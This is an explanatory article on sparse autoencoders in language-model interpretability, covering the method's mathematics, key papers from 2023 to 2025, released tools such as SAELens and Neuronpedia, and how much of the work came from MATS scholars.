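# MATS scholars' contributions to sparse autoencoder research

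## What a sparse autoencoder does and what counts as MATS work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state of the model as a short list of active features, many of which a person can describe in a few words, such as text in Arabic script or DNA sequences. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a trained network computes its outputs. The use of SAEs spread quickly in 2023 and 2024, and participants in MATS, a mentorship program for people entering AI safety research, did part of the early work. Much of the rest came from the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the open research group EleutherAI, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

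### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector and adds to it. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token's vector separately through a bank of neurons. Here, an activation is the vector that the model computes for one token in the residual stream, an attention part or an MLP part.

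The texts on which a single MLP neuron fires strongly often have nothing in common, which makes it hard to understand an MLP layer neuron by neuron. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 fires on both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The residual stream is even harder to interpret this way because it has no neurons. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning, since one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing the model's behavior.

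A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, the network kept more than two, in overlapping directions. When directions overlap, one active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbors. This interference does little harm if features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out much of it. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize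 to real networks".

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried to avoid the problem by training models whose neurons each respond to a single feature. They gave this up because a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several features, can give a lower loss even without superposition. Suppose that four equally likely features each predict a different next token, and that a single on-off neuron has to help with the prediction. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model is certain a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The remaining option was to train the model as usual and decompose its activations afterwards.

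### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a code f, a list of numbers with one entry for each feature. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation of x. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, with the symbols simplified:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The SAE learns the matrices E and D and the constant vectors b and c. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Some papers call the features latents. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and together the directions form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than x has dimensions. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the feature activations, and the constant α sets its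 weight. The directions all have length one. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction.

A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The code (1.2, 1.6, 0) reconstructs it exactly from the first two directions, and the code (0, 0, 2) reconstructs it exactly from the third. Training favors the second code because its entries sum to 2.0 rather than 2.8, which gives it a smaller penalty. Mixtures of the two codes also reconstruct the activation exactly, and their penalty falls steadily as the third direction's share grows. If the model has a feature along (0.6, 0.8), the SAE has found it with the second code, whereas the first code would have split it into two meaningless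 parts.

The encoder computes that code in a single step, and it cannot do so perfectly for every input. With the weights (1, −0.75), (−4/3, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) for the three features, and no constants, it gives exactly (0, 0, 2) for the activation above. For the activation (1, 0), it gives (1, 0, 0.6), where the 0.6 is an error. Adding a constant of −0.6 to the third feature would remove the error, but would also lower the correct value for the first activation from 2 to 1.4. Slower algorithms can do better. Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple encoder partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access, since the model's own layers are about as simple as the encoder.

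The penalty also makes even an ideal encoder slightly underestimate a feature's strength. If only the third feature is active, with strength s, the loss is (2 − s)² + αs, which is lowest at s = 2 − α/2 rather than at the true strength of 2.

Researchers often judge an SAE by its L0 and its dead features. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. In the example, the code (1.2, 1.6, 0) has two active features and (0, 0, 2) has one. Researchers want a low L0, but a count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so the loss uses the sum of activations instead. A larger α lowers L0 and makes the reconstruction worse. A dead feature is a dictionary entry that never activates. It wastes capacity and tends to stay dead, because ReLU passes no training signal back through an entry whose output is zero. Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for dead entries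 and reset those entries' encoder weights to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

The loss does not measure whether a person can understand a feature. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would track this but found none, so they read features by hand, counted how often each one fired, checked reconstruction error, and tested on toy models where they knew the answer.

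### The MATS program

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, began as a joint initiative of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and a group in Berkeley also concerned with existential risk. Formerly called SERI MATS, it is now an independent program. It calls its participants fellows, but in 2023 and 2024 it called them scholars. The program is divided into streams, each led by a research mentor who chooses the applicants and guides their projects.

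The summer 2023 and winter 2023-24 cohorts matter most here. In summer 2023, 60 scholars worked with 15 mentors, according to the program's retrospective by Rocket, Gil and colleagues. The mentors included Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, who both appear throughout the SAE literature. The scholars trained remotely for a month and then spent about eight weeks on research, most of them in Berkeley. Roughly a fifth of the final projects were in mechanistic interpretability. In winter 2023-24 the program had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, and 52% of the closing presentations were on some kind of interpretability, partly because of Nanda's stream. He took 30 people into a remote training phase, where he lectured on SAEs and the group read *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. Ten of them went on to the research phase. The organizers concluded that mechanistic interpretability had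 taken up too much of the program and planned to reduce its share.

Eight or ten weeks is short for a research paper. Scholars who want to continue can apply for an extension of about four months, often at a shared office in London, with less supervision. MATS accepted 25 of 33 extension applicants after the summer 2023 cohort and 36 of 50 after the following winter. It reported that about three quarters of the scholars in the April to July 2024 extension published something, counting blog posts and code as well as papers. Many of them said the extension was the only part of the program in which they produced work they could show to others. A winter scholar's paper may therefore be dated well after the winter.

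### Which papers count as MATS work

The clearest evidence that work was done at MATS is a statement by its authors. For example, *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* opens with a note that the work was done in a two-week research sprint at MATS. Such sprints were part of the training phase, and most of Nanda's trainees went no further, so the note doesn't establish whether the authors continued in the program.

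Other papers have no such note where a reader would look for it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduced a relative of the SAE that imitates an MLP layer, and its title page gives the two lead authors' affiliations as Yale and Columbia. On its research pages, MATS marks the fellows among each paper's authors, here Dunefsky and Chlenski. MATS has a reason to list many papers, and an entry does not show how much of the work took place during the program. But an entry does show which authors took part in MATS, and that is enough to call a paper MATS work in the sense that a scholar helped to write it.

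A former scholar's name among the authors is weaker evidence that a paper is MATS work. MATS lists Joseph Bloom as a fellow on the paper by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, who trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers. Bloom is also an author of the paper in which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues questioned whether SAEs find a complete set of indivisible features, but that paper counts as MATS work because Leask, Bussmann and Michael Pearce were fellows on it. *A is for Absorption* is an example of an alumnus's later work on SAEs, not a product of MATS. A team at LASR Labs, a separate London program, wrote it in 2024 under Bloom's supervision.

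Even when a paper is firmly tied to MATS, the program shares the credit with others. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists MATS as one of four affiliations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether SAEs help to detect concepts in a model's activations, and one of the five authors was a MATS fellow.

| Work | Subject | MATS fellows | All authors |
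|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | SAEs on language models | 1 | 5 |
| Kissane and colleagues | SAEs on attention outputs | 3 | 5 |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | Transcoders | 2 | 3 |
| Leask and colleagues | Completeness of SAE features | 3 | 8 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | SAEs for detecting concepts | 1 | 5 |

Fellows fill ten of the 26 places, and each of the five papers has Nanda or Sharkey as an author. During the same period, Nanda was also doing his own SAE research on Google DeepMind's interpretability team with Arthur Conmy, another author of the attention paper. Mentors' contributions varied a great deal. Rocket and colleagues found that in the summer 2023 cohort, about a quarter of scholars had complete control over their research direction, another quarter picked a project from a list or were assigned one, and the rest were somewhere in between. Readers cannot tell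 from an author list which arrangement applied to a given paper. The outside organizations are also not wholly separate from the program. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, is a MATS alumnus, and MATS quotes him in its call for applicants as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

### Whether the papers would have appeared anyway

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, through summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Ten percent said that MATS had brought it forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said that MATS had made its quality much higher.

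The 78% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it pools "possibly" with "probably", and answering "possibly" concedes very little. It is also higher than the share who had published anything, so it presumably covers only those who answered the question about a publication. More than half of the alumni did not reply, there was no comparison group, and the results do not report SAE research separately. The survey also came too early to cover the winter 2023-24 cohort, which had a large share of interpretability projects. MATS cautioned that the sample in a later survey, with 123 respondents in 2025, leans heavily toward engaged and successful alumni, and that their view of the program's effect is subjective, not a controlled estimate. Both warnings also apply to the 2024 figures. Half of the summer 2023 scholars had said that without MATS they might have spent those months on independent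 research, so some of them would probably have written something anyway.

Sparse autoencoders would very probably have been applied to language models in 2023 even without MATS. When Bricken and colleagues published Anthropic's results that October, they described the interim reports that led up to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues as independent investigations of the same approach. This is better evidence than a survey, though it concerns the method rather than any one paper.

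## Training dictionaries on language models and releasing them

The work that led to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues began at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, where Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested whether an SAE recovers the features that generated a set of activations or just finds a convenient way to encode them. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers built artificial activations from directions drawn at random. They used twice as many directions as dimensions and made only a few active in each example. To score the SAE, they found the dictionary direction most similar to each true direction and averaged these similarities. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE recovered nearly all the true directions, even when its dictionary was several times larger than necessary.

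SAEs trained on a small language model behaved quite differently from those trained on the artificial data. Follow-up work in early 2023 looked more promising, but only on extremely small models.

In mid-2023, in the lead-up to MATS, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs replicated the artificial-data experiment and published their code, since Conjecture's was proprietary. Within a few weeks they had extended the replication to a six-layer transformer with a residual stream of only 32 dimensions. Because they did not know the model's true feature directions, they trained dictionaries of different sizes and checked whether the same features appeared in each. This check followed the Conjecture report's reasoning that there are many possible wrong dictionaries but only one correct one. Some features had a nearly identical counterpart in a larger dictionary, while others matched nothing there better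 than a random direction would. The method was therefore finding some repeatable features, but Cunningham and Riggs had not yet shown that these were easier to interpret than neurons.

### Dictionaries for the Pythia models

Cunningham and colleagues made that comparison in their September 2023 paper. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two open models from EleutherAI with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and worked mainly on the residual stream. They tied the SAE's weights, meaning that the encoder and decoder shared one matrix. The same direction therefore detects a feature and represents it in the reconstruction, and the SAE needs half the memory. Each run used between 5 and 50 million activations and took less than an hour on one GPU.

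To measure interpretability, they used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons. They gave GPT-4 five text fragments that strongly activated a feature, along with the activation on each token, and it wrote a short explanation of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on ten other fragments, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

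They scored 150 features from the SAEs and 150 from each of four alternatives. Two of these were the individual coordinates of the residual stream and random directions. The others were principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the distribution of values differs most from a bell curve. The SAE features scored clearly higher in the early layers, but ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the SAE had almost no advantage in the final layer.

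Even in the early layers, many of the explanations were poor. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The second feature, which GPT-4 had described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, and the third, for the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the decline in scores in later layers might come from the SAEs or from the scoring. A late feature may be best described by its effect on the next token, but GPT-4 had only the text that activated it.

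Dictionary size made little difference to the interpretability scores. Dictionaries with fewer features than the activation has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, though larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately.

Next they asked whether the features matter to the model's behavior. In the indirect object task, a model reads that Alice and Bob went to the store and that Alice gave a snack to someone, and it should answer "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues also ran the model on an altered sentence, with a name such as Vanessa in place of Bob, and recorded the features there. They then carried some of those features over to the original sentence by editing the residual stream at each token:

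x′ = x + Σ (f̄ᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i in the original sentence, f̄ᵢ is its activation in the altered one, dᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over the features chosen for the edit. An automated search over 50 examples ranked the features by usefulness. At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the SAE needed fewer features and smaller edits than PCA to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the altered sentence. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty showed no such advantage, so sparsity seems to explain the result.

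Changing every feature still did not exactly reproduce the model's predictions for the altered sentence. The formula does not change the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that part still comes from the original sentence. A stronger sparsity penalty made the remaining gap larger.

They also examined single features by hand. One fired almost only on apostrophes, and its weakest activations fell on other punctuation. Removing it from the residual stream reduced the model's prediction of "s" the most, the letter that follows an apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives. Two other features covered the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". By contrast, the residual stream coordinate that best tracked apostrophes also responded moderately to many other tokens. Because they went looking for the apostrophe feature, it does not show how clean most features are.

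The paper reported two limitations. First, replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, and its logarithm is the usual loss, which rose by about 0.47. Second, the dictionaries for the MLP layers had dead features. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might fire often enough to score, leaving fewer usable features than neurons. The early layers were an exception, and using separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more features alive.

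Cunningham was the only one of the five authors to list MATS as an affiliation, and according to the acknowledgments, the program greatly helped him. He shared the lead equally with Aidan Ewart and Riggs, and all three listed EleutherAI, which also received the donated computing power for the project. MATS deserves some credit for the paper, but the idea came from Conjecture and the work began before the program did.

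### Anthropic's larger experiment on a smaller model

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on a much simpler model, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They used 8 billion activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues had used, and found that more data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, though they studied one with 4,096 most closely.

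They also periodically reset dead features, which had held back the Pythia work on MLP layers, and called this method resampling. Resampling only partly solved the problem. In the widest dictionaries, most features still fired too rarely to be of much use, as Anthropic's team noted in the February 2024 issue of its *Circuits Updates*.

Bricken and colleagues acknowledged the Conjecture and Cunningham work as independent, though Trenton Bricken had commented on the Conjecture report and replicated its artificial-data experiment. Anthropic later moved to the residual stream too, and in the March 2024 issue it cited Cunningham and colleagues as the precedent for an SAE on an 18-layer model. By May, Cunningham was at Anthropic and a co-author of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied SAEs to the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet.

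### Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 Small

In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for other researchers to download and use. He trained them on GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model that interpretability researchers had already studied extensively. Bloom states in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) that he produced them in the winter 2023-24 MATS cohort, with Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors. OpenAI had made SAEs for the same model in December 2023.

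Bloom trained 12 SAEs on GPT-2 Small, one on the residual stream as it enters each layer. Each has 24,576 features, 32 times the stream's 768 dimensions. L0 rose from about 12 at the first layer to 71 at the tenth, then fell to between 54 and 59. Replacing the real activations with one SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss from about 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, and the increase was generally larger at later layers. About a fifth of the features were dead in some early layers, but none were dead from the seventh layer on.

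| Work | Model | Place in the model | Training data per SAE | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and 410M | Mainly residual stream | 5 to 50 million activations | Half to 8 times the dimension |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | MLP layer | 8 billion activations | 512 to 131,072 |
| Bloom | GPT-2 Small | Residual stream | 300 million tokens | 24,576 |

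Bloom took much of his training method from Anthropic. As Anthropic had advised, he started the SAE's constant vector b at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to them. This seemed to prevent features that fire on a large share of tokens. Such features improve the reconstruction but are hard to interpret. Following Conmy, he also increased the learning rate gradually at the start of training, which kept more features alive.

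He also adopted ghost gradients, a replacement for resampling that Anthropic had described only weeks before in the January issue of its *Circuits Updates* (2024). Ghost gradients supply the training signal that ReLU blocks, in a second calculation that involves only the dead features:

1. Replace ReLU with the exponential function, which is positive and rising everywhere, so that even a dead feature produces some output.
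2. Scale the combined output of the dead features to half the length of the error that the SAE left in its ordinary reconstruction.
3. Add a term to the loss that rewards the dead features for matching this error.

The dead features then move toward whatever the active features fail to reconstruct. The second calculation roughly doubles the compute needed for training, but Anthropic judged this worthwhile because more than half the features in a very large SAE could die even with resampling.

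The day after Bloom published, a reader pointed out an error in his version. His code applied ReLU before the exponential, so a dead feature's negative input always became 0 and then 1. The encoder weights of dead features therefore still got no signal, which was the problem the method was meant to solve. Bloom ran further tests and reported that the SAEs were still quite good. The later layers had few dead features mainly because he had made the dictionaries smaller. A correct version reduced the number of dead features further.

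The error also changes the meaning of Bloom's most striking practical claim, that training time had fallen from 20 hours to 3. The 20-hour run trained about 50,000 features on a billion tokens, and the 3-hour run trained about 25,000 on 300 million. An SAE's computation grows with the number of features times the number of tokens, so the second run needed about 6.7 times less computation. Training time fell by about the same factor, so the training itself had hardly become faster. But the smaller run achieved a similar L0 and reconstruction accuracy. Ghost gradients can't explain much of this improvement, since they were not working properly. The better starting point, the gradual learning rate and the end of the disruptive resampling are more likely causes, but Bloom had not separated their effects.

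Anthropic also lost confidence in ghost gradients. In February 2024 it reported a bug of its own, which had treated every feature as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the results slightly worse, and ghost gradients made little difference on larger models. By the April issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic had dropped both ghost gradients and resampling. It now let the decoder's directions vary in length, included that length in the sparsity penalty, and increased the penalty gradually at the start of training. Fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training.

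Readers found a more serious limitation in the GPT-2 SAEs. One reader, who had released dictionaries for Pythia-70M, could not reproduce Bloom's loss figures. Riggs found that this was because Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, and their reconstructions became much worse on longer ones. This is probably because GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in a text, and the SAEs had not been trained on the later positions. Another reader objected that a rise of nearly 0.3 in the loss was substantial, about the difference between Pythia-410M and the seven times larger Pythia-2.8B on another dataset. Bloom accepted that he should have called the reconstructions good only relative to his earlier ones, though researchers disagreed about how much this loss measure matters.

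### From MATS SAE Training to SAELens

Bloom had not planned to share his training code, but he published it as *MATS SAE Training* after others told him they found it useful. He warned in the instructions that he did not know whether all the tests still worked. A user could load one of the GPT-2 SAEs with a few lines of code, or train a new one by filling in a list of settings.

In 2024, the code became a maintained software package called SAELens. David Chanin contributed the change that made it installable as a package, according to a change log published by the software security company Safety. A 2024 package page lists Bloom and Chanin as maintainers, and the current documentation adds Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong as authors. SAELens also works with models outside the library for which Bloom first wrote it.

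Chanin was the active developer of SAELens by January 2026, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). Recent additions include several newer kinds of SAE and a training method for JumpReLU SAEs, which set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The method came from a note that Cunningham co-wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), and Chanin worked on its use in SAELens during a later MATS cohort. At the start of May 2026, DepScope's *sae-lens* page listed 239 versions and about 18,000 downloads a week. Automated systems account for an unknown share of such downloads, so the figure shows that the package is in use but not how many researchers rely on it.

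### Feature dashboards and Neuronpedia

A dictionary of 24,576 features is of little use without a quick way to inspect them. Anthropic had published a dashboard for each of its own features, showing the texts that activate the feature most and the tokens it makes more or less likely. Callum McDougall wrote an open version, later called SAE-Vis, and Bloom included it in his code with McDougall's permission. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also used it, and a later tool, *SAEDashboard*, extends it to produce dashboards in large numbers. Bloom's use of the visualizer is MATS work, but there is no evidence that McDougall wrote it at MATS.

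Neuronpedia, the website where most people now see such dashboards, also began outside MATS. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. He turned it into a game in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of neurons. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), Lin credits Bloom's direction for the decision in early 2024 to end the game and support interpretability researchers instead. Soon after Bloom's release, Lin put more than 3,000 features from each of the 12 layers online, where anyone could browse them and submit explanations for scoring.

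Bloom was still at MATS when *Announcing Neuronpedia* appeared in March 2024. It describes Lin as the full-time engineer and Bloom as an adviser on direction and product management, with a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. The site already held more than 600,000 dashboards, including those for Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski's attention SAEs. The announcement calls the site's automatic explanations, which GPT-3.5 wrote, "not currently amazing". MATS therefore contributed a scholar's guidance and some of the first SAEs on the site, but Lin built the site.

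Large laboratories also came to use Neuronpedia. Google DeepMind (2024) thanked Lin, Bloom and Tigges when it released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia also hosts the demonstration of Gemma Scope 2, for which Google DeepMind (2025) trained more than a trillion parameters in total, compared with about 450 million in Bloom's 12 SAEs. Bloom's SAEs were still available in November 2026 on Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page, alongside sets from OpenAI and Apollo Research. That month, the site added a set of GPT-2 directions based on ICA, the strongest alternative to SAEs that Cunningham and colleagues tested in 2023.

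## Using dictionaries to explain attention and MLP layers

Bloom's SAEs break down the residual stream as it enters each layer. They help describe what information the model has at that point, but not what the layer then does with it. In the first half of 2024, MATS scholars in Nanda's stream applied dictionaries to the two parts of a layer, attention and MLP, to trace how some features give rise to others. Researchers call these chains of cause and effect circuits.

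### Attention layers

The attention part of a layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives a weight to every token so far and takes a weighted sum of vectors from those tokens. A linear map then combines the sums from all the heads, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and each head's sum has 64 dimensions.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, joined the 12 sums in a layer end to end and trained one SAE on the resulting vector of 768 numbers. A separate SAE for each head could have missed features that the model spreads over several heads. An SAE trained after the linear map should find the same features, but by then the heads' contributions are mixed together. In the joined vector, each head has its own block of coordinates, so a feature's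 direction d splits into one slice per head. The length of a slice shows roughly how strongly that head writes the feature. For feature i and head k, in a layer with n heads, the score is:

hᵢₖ = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖ + … + ‖dᵢₙ‖)

In a layer with two heads, a feature whose slices have lengths 0.8 and 0.6 would be attributed 57% to the first head and 43% to the second. These percentages depend only on the SAE's weights. The researchers could also calculate each head's contribution to the feature's activation on a particular text, because the input to the encoder's ReLU is a sum with one part from each head.

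The SAEs for GPT-2 Small had an L0 between 3 and 21. They recovered between 76% and 99% of the loss, on a scale where a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and replacing the activations with zeros scores 0%. Kissane and colleagues also examined 30 random live features per layer by hand and judged 80% of them interpretable on average. The share ranged from 60% to 97% across layers, but these samples are small. The worst layer's 18 out of 30 is compatible with a true share of about 40% to 77%. Kissane also trained the SAEs he evaluated.

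The one test on a larger model went less well. Bloom trained an SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. The SAE had an L0 of 90 and a loss recovered of 75%, and 66% of its sampled features were interpretable. It used over four times as many features per token as any of the GPT-2 SAEs but reconstructed its layer less well than all of them. The paper's main findings all concern GPT-2 Small.

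Krzyzanowski inspected all 144 heads in that model by reading the ten highest-scoring features for each. The ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the team estimated that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic. The estimate relies on one person's sense of which features belong together, and a broader description might have covered some features that seemed unrelated. The team did check one head, head 2 in layer 10, without using SAEs. Its features had suggested that it copies digits and also completes web addresses, and removing it hurt performance on both tasks more than removing any other head in that layer.

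The SAEs also helped to explain why models have several induction heads, which seem to do the same job. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text has reached "A" again, the head attends to "B". GPT-2 Small has two such heads in layer 5, and the top features of one of them fired mostly where at least two tokens in a row had repeated. In a test on sequences of random tokens, this head's average attention to the correct token rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 once two or more tokens matched, whereas the other head's was already at 0.7 with one. When the researchers edited real passages so that only one token matched, the first head's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's remained at 0.43.

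Kissane and colleagues got their best result on the indirect object task, which Cunningham and colleagues had also used. If John and Mary go to a store and John then gives someone milk, the model should predict that the recipient is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the induction heads send a signal about the position of the repeated name, but could not tell what the signal was. Kissane and colleagues removed the layer 5 features one at a time and found three that mattered. All three fired on a repeated name, depending on whether the name first appeared before or after the word "and".

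To test this without SAEs, the team changed the names, added filler at the start and put more filler between the two mentions of John, but kept the name's position relative to "and". They then took the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name in this altered text and inserted them into the original run. The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against replacing those outputs with zeros. When the only change to the text was replacing "and" with "alongside", the model kept just 43%. Because this test does not depend on the SAE, it is good evidence that an SAE can suggest a correct explanation that earlier methods had missed.

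These SAEs describe what a head passes on, but not why it attends to one token rather than another. That depends on other vectors, the queries and keys, which the head compares to set its attention weights. The sprint project *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* trained SAEs on those vectors in two small models and found some interpretable features in every head it covered.

According to *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* (2024), the attention work also began as a two-week sprint, on a two-layer model, and continued in the winter 2023-24 cohort. Nanda suggested the project and supervised it with Conmy. By the time the full paper appeared, researchers at Google DeepMind had used an early draft to train attention SAEs on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

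### MLP layers

An SAE can break down the output of an MLP layer, but it does not give a general account of how the layer produces that output. Each SAE feature combines very many neurons, and each neuron has its own nonlinearity. Suppose an earlier feature feeds into a ReLU neuron. If other inputs keep the neuron well below zero, the earlier feature has no effect, and if they keep it above zero, the full effect gets through. A researcher can measure the combined effect across neurons on one text, but it may be quite different on another.

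Dunefsky and colleagues avoided the problem by training a substitute for the MLP layer. Their transcoder takes the layer's input x and predicts its output from a few active features z:

z = ReLU(Ex + c)

MLP(x) ≈ Dz + b

Loss = ‖MLP(x) − (Dz + b)‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The loss is the same as for an SAE, except that the target is the layer's output and not the transcoder's own input. Each feature now has an encoder vector e, which reads from the residual stream before the MLP, and a direction d, which writes to the stream after it. If feature i in one layer is active, it adds zᵢdᵢ to the stream. Feature j in a later layer then receives:

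zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the text. The second is a fixed product of weights. If this product is 0.5, an activation of 4 always adds 2 to the input of feature j, apart from a rescaling step that the model applies before each layer. Effects that pass through an attention head need an extra factor for that head, and the method treats the head's attention weights as given.

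A feature may have strong fixed connections to many earlier features, but only a few of those are active on a given text. The method keeps the features that contribute most and repeats the calculation for each one, working back toward the input tokens. In one exercise, the researchers tried to identify a layer 8 feature from its connections alone, without looking at any text that activates it. They correctly concluded that it fires on semicolons between citations in parentheses.

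The researchers trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For a given L0, the transcoders preserved the model's predictions about as well as SAEs did. This surprised the researchers, who had expected imitating a layer's computation to be harder than reconstructing a vector. In a blind comparison, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features. The difference could easily be chance, so the comparison shows only that transcoder features are about as interpretable as SAE features. Errors did add up across layers, and replacing all 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 Small with transcoders raised its loss from 3.59 to 4.23.

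As a harder test, Dunefsky and colleagues applied transcoders to a circuit that others had already studied. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small favors two-digit endings greater than 37. Michael Hanna and two co-authors had shown in 2023 that the MLP in layer 10 matters for this, and had analyzed its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoder features in that layer that respond to particular ranges of starting years and make later years more likely. Keeping only a handful of these features preserved the behavior better than keeping equally few neurons. When more were kept, the neurons did better, because the full set of neurons reproduces the layer exactly and a transcoder does not. Transcoders therefore gave a shorter but somewhat less accurate explanation of this circuit.

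### Anthropic's circuit tracing

Sam Marks and a group at Anthropic that included Adly Templeton proposed the transcoder before Dunefsky and colleagues studied it. In their paper, Dunefsky and colleagues thank Joshua Batson of Anthropic for the conversation that prompted the project. The scholars contributed by training transcoders on several models, comparing them carefully with SAEs, and working out how to find circuits with them.

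Anthropic then used that method. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, including Hoagy Cunningham, described how to graph the steps by which a model arrives at its next token. They write that the graph's core logic is "essentially the same as that of Dunefsky et al." Each connection is again an activation multiplied by a weight, with the attention weights held fixed. The only other work they name as similarly close to theirs is by Ge and colleagues.

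Anthropic's main addition was the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graphs. When a model completed the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues also added a better way to prune the graph, an interactive display, and nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. An 18-layer model gave the same top prediction on half of the test prompts when the largest cross-layer transcoder replaced its MLP layers, and ordinary transcoders did worse.

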